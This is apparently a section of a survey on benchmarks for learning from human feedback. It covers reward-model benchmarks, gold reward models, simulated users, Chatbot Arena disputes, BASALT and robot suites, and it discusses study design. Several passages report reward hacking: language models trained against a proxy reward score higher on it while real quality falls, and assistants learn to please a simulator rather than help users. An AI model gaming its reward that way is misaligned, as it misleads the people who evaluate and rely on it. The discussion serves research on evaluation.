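Accuracy on human votes predicted these scores well, with a correlation of 0.77, while scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with them. But with only nine models, the 95% interval for the 0.77 correlation is roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures with the same nine results, so some would probably fit well by chance. They chose reward models already near the top of RewardBench, so the negative correlation is weak evidence of how well RewardBench weeds out bad ones.

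### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues compared two reward models that scored almost the same on three benchmarks. Training a language model with one of them, Qwen3-14B, raised the language model's average score on other tests. When they used the other, RRM-32B, the reward kept rising during training but the average score fell sharply.

The reward models' explanations may account for the difference. In one of the paper's examples, a user is upset about a failed presentation. A reward model correctly picks the kinder answer, but its explanation cites the answer's bullet points. A language model trained on that judgement might learn to write more bullet points. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had explanations that didn't match a reference, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

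Lai and colleagues propose counting a reward model's choice as correct only if its reason also matches a reference explanation. This stricter score had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 with the quality of the trained language model, against 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. The size of this gap depends heavily on one reward model, RRM-32B. Correlations calculated from the published scores of the other six are 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score and 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy. These still favour the stricter score, but six models are too few to be conclusive. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reasons matched them, so the score partly measures agreement with one company's model.

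Shang and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which some wrong scores help training. Suppose a language model gives an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and a bad one 69% of the time. Their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, for an average of −0.44. In the simplified model that Shang and colleagues analyse, training pushes each answer up by

probability × (reward − average reward)

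The push is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the excellent answer and 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the mediocre one. The mediocre answer therefore becomes more common much faster, and the language model can keep producing it for a long time. If a faulty reward model gives the mediocre answer −1 as well, the average falls to −0.98, the push on the mediocre answer becomes slightly negative, and the excellent answer overtakes it. A benchmark would lower the reward model's score for this error, even though the error sped up training.

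They used this analysis to design an accuracy score that ignores a wrong ranking when the reward model rates all the rejected answers below the language model's average, because training won't make such answers more common. The new score usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlations with those results also stayed below 0.4. It also depends on the language model, so a leaderboard couldn't publish one score that holds for every model.

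*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims that its scores correlate much more strongly with both answer-picking and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. Benchmark developers have good reason to report such correlations, but they should say how many reward models each one is based on and whether it holds without the extreme cases.

### A large model in place of people

Shang and colleagues had no true reward for written answers, so they used a reward model called ArmoRM as a substitute, known as a "gold" reward model. A gold reward model labels the training data, scores the result or does both, much as B-Pref's simulated teachers do for the walker. Unlike those teachers, it has itself learned from preference data, so its mistakes become part of the definition of a good answer.

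The setup became well known through *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained smaller reward models on a gold model's labels. When they trained a language model against one of the smaller reward models, its score from that reward model kept rising, while its score from the gold model rose and then fell. Tracking this with people instead of a gold model would require new human judgements at every stage of training.

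Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used the gold setup to study how a language model should choose its questions. Their simulated person was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The language model was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma. For every prompt, the simulator scored two answers, used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the scores into the probability of preferring each answer, and picked one at random according to those probabilities.

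The simplest method tested, offline training, used only comparisons between answers from the original language model. The best method updated the language model and its reward model after every 64 choices. Like Christiano and colleagues' system, it also used disagreement between predictions to select which pairs to compare. The language model wrote 16 answers to a prompt, which gave 120 possible pairs, and the software selected the pair on which the predictions of 100 small networks attached to the reward model varied most.

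In one example, the prompt was to classify a comment as positive or negative. The least useful pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most useful was "positive" and "Neutral."

With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched offline training on 200,000. That tenfold reduction was measured, but the paper's thousandfold reduction is an extrapolation in which the new method uses a million choices and offline training uses a billion. The training set had 200,000 prompts, with one choice for each, so the projection for offline training assumes 5,000 times as many choices as the data contained.

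Outsiders can't rerun the experiment because the prompts came from an internal collection, the simulator belongs to Google, and Asghari and colleagues say they didn't intend to give enough detail to reproduce their results. Another laboratory could test the idea with public prompts and a public reward model. If it also found a tenfold saving, that would be much more convincing than a second run with Gemini.

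The experiment also doesn't show how much human effort the method would save. The same simulator provided the labels and scored the finished language models, so a model could score better by learning the simulator's quirks. People might also find the chosen pairs harder to judge, or disagree about them more. With updates after every 64 choices, collecting 20,000 choices takes more than 300 rounds, so annotators would have to work while the language model trained.

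### Twenty details and a missing full stop

Two groups can get different results from the same algorithm even when the prompts and labels are public. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to reproduce OpenAI's earlier work on summarising Reddit posts. It lists more than 20 details that affect the outcome, and its code and trained models are public.

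One of these details affects whether a language model learns to stop. Software pads short texts with a filler marker to make all texts in a batch the same length, and ignores the filler during training. If the programmer uses the same marker for the end of an answer, the software ignores that too, and the language model never learns when to finish. Someone comparing two reward models with this code might blame the reward models for the rambling answers.

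Huang and colleagues' models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. This shows that the public code works, but it isn't an exact replication because the models differ in size. Huang and colleagues also found, as OpenAI had, that larger models gained more from the training, which is better evidence that they replicated OpenAI's results.

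Current libraries such as TRL, OpenRLHF, verl and Open Instruct save researchers from solving all these problems again. But results from different libraries aren't comparable by default, because each library has its own settings and changes over time. Software can also limit which experiments researchers run. Language models split text into pieces called tokens, and different families split it differently. Malik and colleagues found it complicated to combine a reward model and a language model that use different tokens, so they ran PPO only with reward models that used the same tokens as the language model. Their finding about matching families therefore comes from a restricted set of reward models.

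### Conversations with simulated users

So far, each comparison has involved a single prompt and a single answer. In a longer conversation, the user's next message depends on the answer they just got. A fixed dataset contains no reply to a new answer, the same problem it had with corrections to the car in the valley. Researchers therefore use another language model to play the user.

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) compared user simulators with real users. They gave each simulator the opening part of 4,000 WildChat conversations kept out of training, then compared its next message with what the user had written. Some simulators had only instructions to behave like a user, while others had trained on real conversations. A third kind had also learned to produce a private evaluation before each message, with a thought, a rating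 from 1 to 5 and a reaction such as "critique".

| Simulator | Criticises when real users did (F1, out of 100) | Resemblance to users' writing (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, instructed | 79.0 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instructed | 57.3 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 3 27B, instructed | 72.4 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 27B, trained on conversations | 73.8 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 27B, trained with evaluations | 69.9 | 0.85 |

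The resemblance score combines ten statistics of vocabulary, grammar and predictability. Instructed simulators scored poorly, and a larger Gemma model was no more realistic than a small one. Training simulators on real conversations made them much more realistic. An assistant that learns from an instructed simulator therefore trains on messages quite unlike the ones it will receive.

A simulator gets a high F1 score only if it criticises the assistant in most of the places where users did and rarely elsewhere. Users criticised the assistant in 37% of the test messages, because the researchers had selected extra conversations with criticism. A simulator that complained every time would get an F1 of about 53, only slightly below the instructed 4B model's 57.3. In the training conversations, only 14% of the evaluated messages contained criticism, and about 1% contained praise.

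Naous and colleagues say that simulators trained with private evaluations beat instructed ones of the same size at this. Their table shows this for the two smaller sizes, but at 27B the instructed simulator does better. Gemini 3.1 Pro's high score also needs some caution, because Gemini produced the reference reactions by reading the real conversations and then judged whether the simulators' messages, including its own, were critical.

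The private ratings can serve as the reward when an assistant trains on simulated conversations. Naous and colleagues report that this worked about as well as using a separate language model as judge, with less than half the computing. However, the same simulator then writes the user's messages and rates the user's satisfaction. An assistant could learn to get high ratings from that simulator without becoming more useful to anyone else, so the final comparison needs a different judge, preferably people.

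### Gym for language agents

Many language models now search the web, run code or book flights over many steps, which makes them more like the agents in Gymnasium. OpenEnv, which Meta and Hugging Face released in October 2025, applies Gymnasium's interface to such tasks. It keeps `reset` and `step` and adds `state`, which returns information about the current episode. Each environment runs in its own container, a sealed package that includes the software it needs. This makes it easier to share a coding task without separate setup instructions.

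*UserRL* (2025) combines Gym-style environments with simulated users. A language model can use the same calls to ask the user a question, search for information or submit an answer. In the experiments, what the model learned depended on how much credit each turn received and how the software scored the whole conversation. Using GPT-4o as a stronger simulated user helped training, but a cheaper, openly available model also worked.

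A common interface doesn't determine how the user is simulated. Two groups could run the same travel-booking environment through OpenEnv with different language models playing the customer, or with the same model and different instructions. One customer might volunteer a budget and the other mention it only when asked, which would make the second task harder. The environment's version should therefore include the simulator, its exact instructions and its sampling settings. If the simulator is available only through a company's online service, the company can change or withdraw it, making the test impossible to repeat.

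### Public votes and private tests

Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users rather than simulated ones and turns them into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. New prompts arrive every day, so developers can't memorise the questions. Length and formatting may sway voters, so the site also calculates scores that correct for style.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that Chatbot Arena gave large companies an unfair advantage. Some companies could test several private versions of a model and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues also estimate that Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of all the site's data, while 83 openly available models together received 29.7%. In their experiments, training on such data improved performance on Arena-style prompts by up to 112% in relative terms.

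LMArena, the site's operator, replied that the paper contained factual errors and a flawed simulation of the advantage. It said that its testing policy was public and open to any provider, and that it published scores only for models that companies released.

In the study by Frick and colleagues, about 2,000 votes per model gave a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. A rough calculation suggests that if a company tested 27 equally good versions with that many votes each, the highest-scoring one would be rated about 10 points too high on average. Counting only votes cast after release would remove this error, so the operator has a reasonable answer on this point.

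Collecting new votes wouldn't remove the advantage of choosing the version that Arena voters like best. The 27 versions presumably differed, and a company that can try many styles learns which ones win votes. A smaller laboratory that submits one model doesn't learn this, even if the rules allow it to request more tests. Publishing scores only for released models doesn't resolve the complaint about unequal data either.

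Chatbot Arena could publish how many versions each company tested and how many votes each version received. Frick and colleagues themselves tested nine unnamed versions on the site and published all nine scores, including those below the original model's.

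## How general can a benchmark be and still resemble real tasks?

Chatbot Arena's results reflect what users like, but people have to cast new votes for every new model. A formula scores every run of the walker, so no votes are needed, but a two-dimensional robot has little use outside research.

A benchmark can be general by covering many tasks, many types of feedback or many kinds of people. Uni-RLHF has 30 tasks and five types of feedback, but all its published labels come from crowdworkers. Chatbot Arena is open to anyone, but it collects only votes. A benchmark can be realistic because the task resembles something people want done, because a real person takes part, or because there is no formula for success. Pressing a button with a robot arm, as in B-Pref, is a fairly realistic task, but a program gives the feedback and a formula gives the score.

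The lack of a formula for what people want is the hardest feature of real tasks to combine with inexpensive testing. Automatic scoring requires a written reward, but if that reward captured what people want, researchers could train the agent on it directly. Human feedback is therefore least necessary on the tasks that are easiest to score. Researchers usually hide the reward from the agent and use it only for scoring, but this penalises an agent whose teacher wanted something the formula leaves out.

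A more general benchmark also costs more to run with real participants. Ten tasks, three types of feedback and three groups of people make 90 combinations, and testing each with 20 participants would take 1,800 sessions. Broad benchmarks therefore tend to rely on simulated people.

### Ten tasks with one purpose each

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) gives up realism to make failures easier to explain. Each of its ten tiny tasks tests one ability or exposes one common fault. In EarlyTerm+, every step adds 1 point, so the agent should keep going until time runs out. In EarlyTerm−, every step subtracts 1 point, so the agent should end the episode at once.

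They ran three implementations of GAIL, an algorithm that rewards an agent for behaviour that a classifier can't tell apart from an expert's. Two implementations matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while the third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. Each implementation had a built-in bias towards either prolonging episodes or cutting them short, whatever the task. On the walker, where a fall ends the episode, a bias towards longer episodes could be mistaken for good balance.

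Another task, Branching, shows a weakness of learning from comparisons. The agent has to make ten correct choices in a row, with two options each time, and gets no reward until the end. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. Until it succeeds, every clip has a return of 0, so the agent learns nothing from comparing them. The comparison method from 2017 did worse than methods that learn from demonstrations, which only have to copy the route.

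Demonstrations fail on a different task, InitShift. An expert starts at the root of a branching path and walks to the best endpoint. The agent starts further along, on a branch that doesn't lead there, and has to choose between two endpoints the expert never visited. The demonstrations don't show which of the two is better, but a single comparison between them would.

Each score is the average of 15 runs, on a scale from 0 for a random policy to 1 for the best possible one. The tasks are small enough that researchers can do that many runs and also test fixes quickly. Freire and colleagues tested three changes to the comparison method. When the agent acted at random 10% of the time while collecting clips, its scores were similar to the original's or much higher. A bonus for unfamiliar behaviour raised the score on Branching but led to poor results on two tasks with many possible states. On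 a single large task, the bonus's benefit and harm could have cancelled out unnoticed.

The comparisons in *DERAIL* came from the true reward, so its results can reveal faulty code or poor exploration but not whether people find the questions difficult. A method that passes all ten tasks could still fail on a robot.

### A cooking partner

In Overcooked, players share a kitchen and have to divide up the cooking without getting in each other's way. Carroll and colleagues adapted the benchmark from a commercial video game, and it has inspired a lot of later work on agents that cooperate with people. A program can score the team, so an agent can practise with copies of itself without any human players, but testing it with people takes a participant's time for every game.

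Carvalho and colleagues describe a study that compared two such agents. E3T had practised with a noisy copy of itself while learning to predict its partner's moves. CEC had practised only with itself, but in millions of automatically generated environments. E3T succeeded in more episodes with human partners, but people rated CEC higher and found it more adaptive and human-like. In the recorded games, CEC also collided with people less often.

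A benchmark would favour E3T if it reported only the success rate, and CEC if it reported only people's opinions. Which matters more depends on the job. A restaurant owner might care most about the number of meals, while someone who works beside the agent all day might prefer the one that stays out of the way.

Overcooked covers only one kind of task, and its score measures how well an agent works with people, not how well it learns from their feedback. It also has many versions. McDonald and Gonzalez describe the reimplementations as ad hoc and note that the original web interface works only with its own version of the game. Two papers' Overcooked results may therefore be as hard to compare as two papers' Atari results.

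### A robot beside recorded people

*Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024) simulates a robot arm that works next to a person. Its eight tasks include handing over objects, lifting something together and helping with hammering. The simulated people's movements come from recordings of real people, with 8 to 15 recordings per task. During each of the robot's actions, a safety program checks 25 times whether the arm could still stop before hitting the person. If it can't confirm this, the arm follows a stopping path that the program has already checked. In handovers, where contact is necessary, the arm slows to 5 millimetres per second before it touches anyone.

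Recordings make the simulated person's movements realistic, but the person can't respond freely to the robot. If the robot is late for a handover, the recording has to wait. Thumm and colleagues play it slightly forwards and backwards at varying speeds, so that the person appears to fidget, and let it continue once the robot has done its part. This looks better than a frozen figure, but the person never steps back in alarm or leans in to help.

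The researchers tested six tasks with five seeds per method and reported success rates and normalised rewards. Their agents learned to reach a target and to pick up and place an object. They had partial success with lifting something together and handing an object to the person, but failed to take an object from the person or to stack objects together. On the lifting task, agents trained on seven of the nine recordings did only slightly worse on the other two. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the agents would cope with someone who lifts in an unusual way.

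Training took 17.61 seconds per 1,000 steps on ten processor cores, so a run of 3 million steps takes about 15 hours. If each action lasts 200 milliseconds, a real person would have to work with the robot for about 167 hours to give it the same amount of experience. Virtual reality can put real people into a simulation, but Thumm and colleagues rule it out for training from scratch because it would take too long.

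The main weakness for human-in-the-loop research is that the people in the simulation don't teach the agent. The rewards are written in advance, and the best results on tasks with sparse rewards came from giving the agent extra reward for imitating a hand-written expert program. Researchers could add human feedback to the suite, but its published experiments don't include any.

### A house without a reward

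The MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 had no reward formula. Teams trained agents for four tasks in the video game Minecraft: finding a cave, making a waterfall, building an animal pen and building a house. According to the official instructions, which *Learning Mobile Manipulation* (2022) reproduces, the waterfall should be "beautiful" and the picture of it "scenic". The house has to match the style of the village and stand in an appropriate place, and the agent must not damage the village while building it. A program can't easily check whether a house suits its village.

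People therefore scored the agents. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how contractors watched videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world and chose the better one. TrueSkill, a rating system for games, turned thousands of these choices into scores. The organisers checked the leading entries by retraining them from the teams' code, with up to four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback for all four tasks.

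Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report the 2022 results. These are some of the scores, adjusted so that no single task dominates:

| | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-scoring of two expert players | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp, the winning team | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
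| Organisers' imitation baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random agent | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

GoUp wrote rules by hand for the parts of each task that it could describe, and used machine learning for the rest, such as recognising caves and animals. Its agent relied heavily on these scripts and won first place, although the competition was meant to encourage learning from human feedback. KAIROS and KABasalt built their methods around preference comparisons and won research prizes for their ideas, but scored slightly below a baseline that only imitated demonstrations. The gaps are too small to show that using preferences did any harm.

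The 2021 results were similar. None of the top teams used live human feedback. One of them, NotYourRL, trained a reward model on automatically generated preferences. The model predicted more than 80% of them correctly, but the agent's behaviour didn't visibly improve, so the team left the reward model out of its entry.

The organisers deliberately allowed any method, which makes sense for finding out which team can build the best house. To compare ways of using feedback, they would have needed to give every team the same starting agent, demonstrations and feedback budget.

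Human judging also caused practical problems. Shah and colleagues recommend allowing at least three months to evaluate the entries. During the 2021 competition, the public leaderboard had too few judgements to be reliable, and its order was completely different from the final one. Teams also had no reward to measure their progress, so they couldn't easily tell whether a change had helped.

The top three averages in 2021 were 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and the organisers concede that another round of judging might have changed their order. Scores from different years aren't comparable, because each score depends on which other agents took part. The organisers could have linked the two years' scores by re-entering some of the 2021 agents in 2022.

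Judges were more decisive in the second year. They answered "draw" for 80% of pairs in 2021 but only 27–44% in 2022, depending on the task. The agents had improved, but the organisers had also switched from a small group of contractors to Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Milani and colleagues can't separate the effects of these two changes. They do recommend another change they made, requiring judges to explain each choice and discarding poor answers.

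These scores describe agents from 2021 and 2022, so they aren't evidence of what current agents can do. The tasks and judging method remain useful. *BEDD* (2023) provides BASALT demonstrations and evaluations as a dataset for training and testing agents.

### Sharing real robots

BASALT's judging method could also work for physical robots. Several laboratories would set up the same arm, cameras and objects, and run policies trained elsewhere. A judge would watch two policies attempt a task from the same starting position, without knowing who trained them, and choose the better attempt. Every laboratory should run every policy. Otherwise, a policy might look better only because its laboratory had brighter lighting or objects that were easier to grip.

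For example, testing six policies 20 times on each of five tasks would take 600 attempts. At three minutes each, including the time to put the objects back, that is 30 hours of robot time. This is manageable, and much less than the 167 hours that one long training run could take with a person present. It therefore makes sense to share the final test before trying to share the training.

A shared final test shows which robot performs better, but not whether that is because its teachers gave better feedback or because its developers had more data. To compare types of feedback, people in each laboratory would have to teach identical robots for the same length of time. This teaching would take far more work than judging the final test.

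### From a grid world to Super Mario

Researchers often start with small tasks and hope the results will hold for larger ones. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, warn against relying on this. They say reward shaping, which adds rewards to guide an agent, was effective and easy for all types of users in a grid world, but ineffective in the game Infinite Mario, even for experts. The warning is sensible, but the three studies they cite don't support it well.

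They cite two studies for the success in a grid world. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) tested their method in two simulated environments, Maze and Taxi, with feedback from a program modelled on a human observer. They also demonstrated a robot in a maze that responded to a user's facial expressions. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* notes that the simulated feedback may not represent people's. The other study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), used raw images from Minecraft's three-dimensional world. Neither study shows that all types of users could easily shape rewards in a grid world.

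The Mario result comes from *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning* (Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues, 2018). The participants were programmers who wrote the extra rewards as code, rather than watching an agent and pressing buttons. Sixteen students worked on Pursuit, in which two predators chase prey on a 20-by-20 grid, and another 16 worked on Mario. Each student had 45 minutes per method, while one expert per game had as much time as he wanted.

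| | Pursuit | Mario |
|---|---|---|
| Possible combinations of state and action | About 46 million | Over 100 billion |
| Practice games in each of the students' tests | 100,000 | 7,500 |
| Time to run a test | A few seconds | Up to half a minute |
| Students whose extra rewards helped | 15 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Time the expert spent on extra rewards | About 3 hours | About 2 hours |
| Did the expert's extra rewards help? | Yes | Yes |

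The Mario expert's success contradicts the survey's "even for expert users", but one person's success doesn't show that experts can usually do it. The students' results differed greatly between the games, but the size of the task isn't the only possible reason. Mario's tests took longer and gave the agent less practice. The standard agent that students had to beat in Mario also used other researchers' simplified description of the game, so it already benefited from human knowledge.

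The games also call for different strategies. In Pursuit, almost any student could think of rewarding a predator for moving towards the prey, and this worked well. The obvious equivalent in Mario is to reward moving right, but that can send Mario into enemies and gaps. Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that the students ran out of time. This is less certain because the expert's first or second attempt at extra rewards was his best.

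Students' opinions of the methods also differed between tasks. One of the three methods was to write code that specified for the agent which situations were similar. On a ten-point scale, students rated its suitability at 5.7 for Pursuit, the lowest of the three, and at 8.3 for Mario, the highest. Yet in Mario it failed for 13 of the 16 students, more than either of the other methods.

Other research shows that some findings do carry over from simple tasks to richer ones. In an earlier study of how people reuse what they have learned, a theory called successor features explained people's behaviour in a grid world with 13 states. Carvalho and colleagues describe a later study that used a larger maze and Craftax, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft. In both, people reached new goals that agents based on successor features couldn't, and a new algorithm predicted people's behaviour better.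 The theory from the grid world needed revision, but the maze finding held in the much richer game, and researchers had to run both experiments to find out which results would carry over.

### Do ratings beat comparisons?

A shared benchmark could be one broad suite, several suites with a common interface, or a sequence that starts with small diagnostic tasks, moves to simulated teachers, and ends with people. Researchers might use such a benchmark to find out whether people should rate clips one at a time or compare them in pairs.

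| Design | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| One broad suite with simulated teachers | Whether ratings or comparisons work better on most tasks, given assumed error rates | How long people take, how consistent they are and which they prefer |
| Separate suites with a common interface | Whether the answer differs between, say, robot arms and building houses | Which is better overall, since the suites have different scores |
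| Steps from small tasks to people | Why one type works better, and whether this holds with people on the final tasks | Whether it holds on tasks that the human study didn't include |

The broad suite looks the most general mainly because it has many tasks. If 20 people each spent an hour on each of 30 tasks, the study would take 600 person-hours. Its organisers would probably use simulated teachers instead, and the study's result might then depend on the error rates they assumed for ratings and comparisons.

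Separate suites can each use a measure that suits their tasks, such as success rates for robot arms and human judgements for houses. BASALT and *Human-Robot Gym* both use Gym's interface, so an agent can connect to either in much the same way. They have no common format for ratings or comparisons, so someone would have to add one. Each suite also needs its own maintainers.

Suppose a person watches 30 clips and rates ten as bad, ten as average and ten as good. These ratings put 300 of the 435 possible pairs in order and leave 135 undecided, because both clips have the same rating. If the person instead compares the same clips in 15 separate pairs, they put only those 15 pairs in order, but these can include close calls that the ratings would miss. Ratings should therefore help more when clips differ widely, and comparisons should help more when most clips are about equally good.

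Researchers could check this on a small task with known rewards, then use simulated teachers to find how many mistakes would cancel the advantage. A study with people would measure how many mistakes they make and how many clips they can judge in an hour.

An early step might reject a method that people would like. If researchers had kept only the agent with the higher success rate in Overcooked, they would have dropped the one people preferred. The early steps should therefore remove methods with clear faults, such as GAIL code that prolongs every episode, but keep those that score only a little lower.

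The best approach to this question is probably a series of steps that ends with human participants in at least two different suites. One could be a simulated robot arm with a hidden reward, and the other BASALT's house-building task. Twenty people could each train one agent with ratings and another with comparisons, spending equal time on each and varying the order. Other people would then watch each teacher's two house-building agents and choose the better one, without knowing which type of feedback had trained which. Ten judges per pair would make 200 judgements, which would take less than seven hours in total at two minutes each.

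Nobody would have to write a formula for a good house. If the agent trained with ratings won for 15 of the 20 teachers, the result would probably not be luck, since a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If comparisons won on the robot arm, researchers would know that whether ratings or comparisons work better depends on the task. An average over both tasks would have hidden this.
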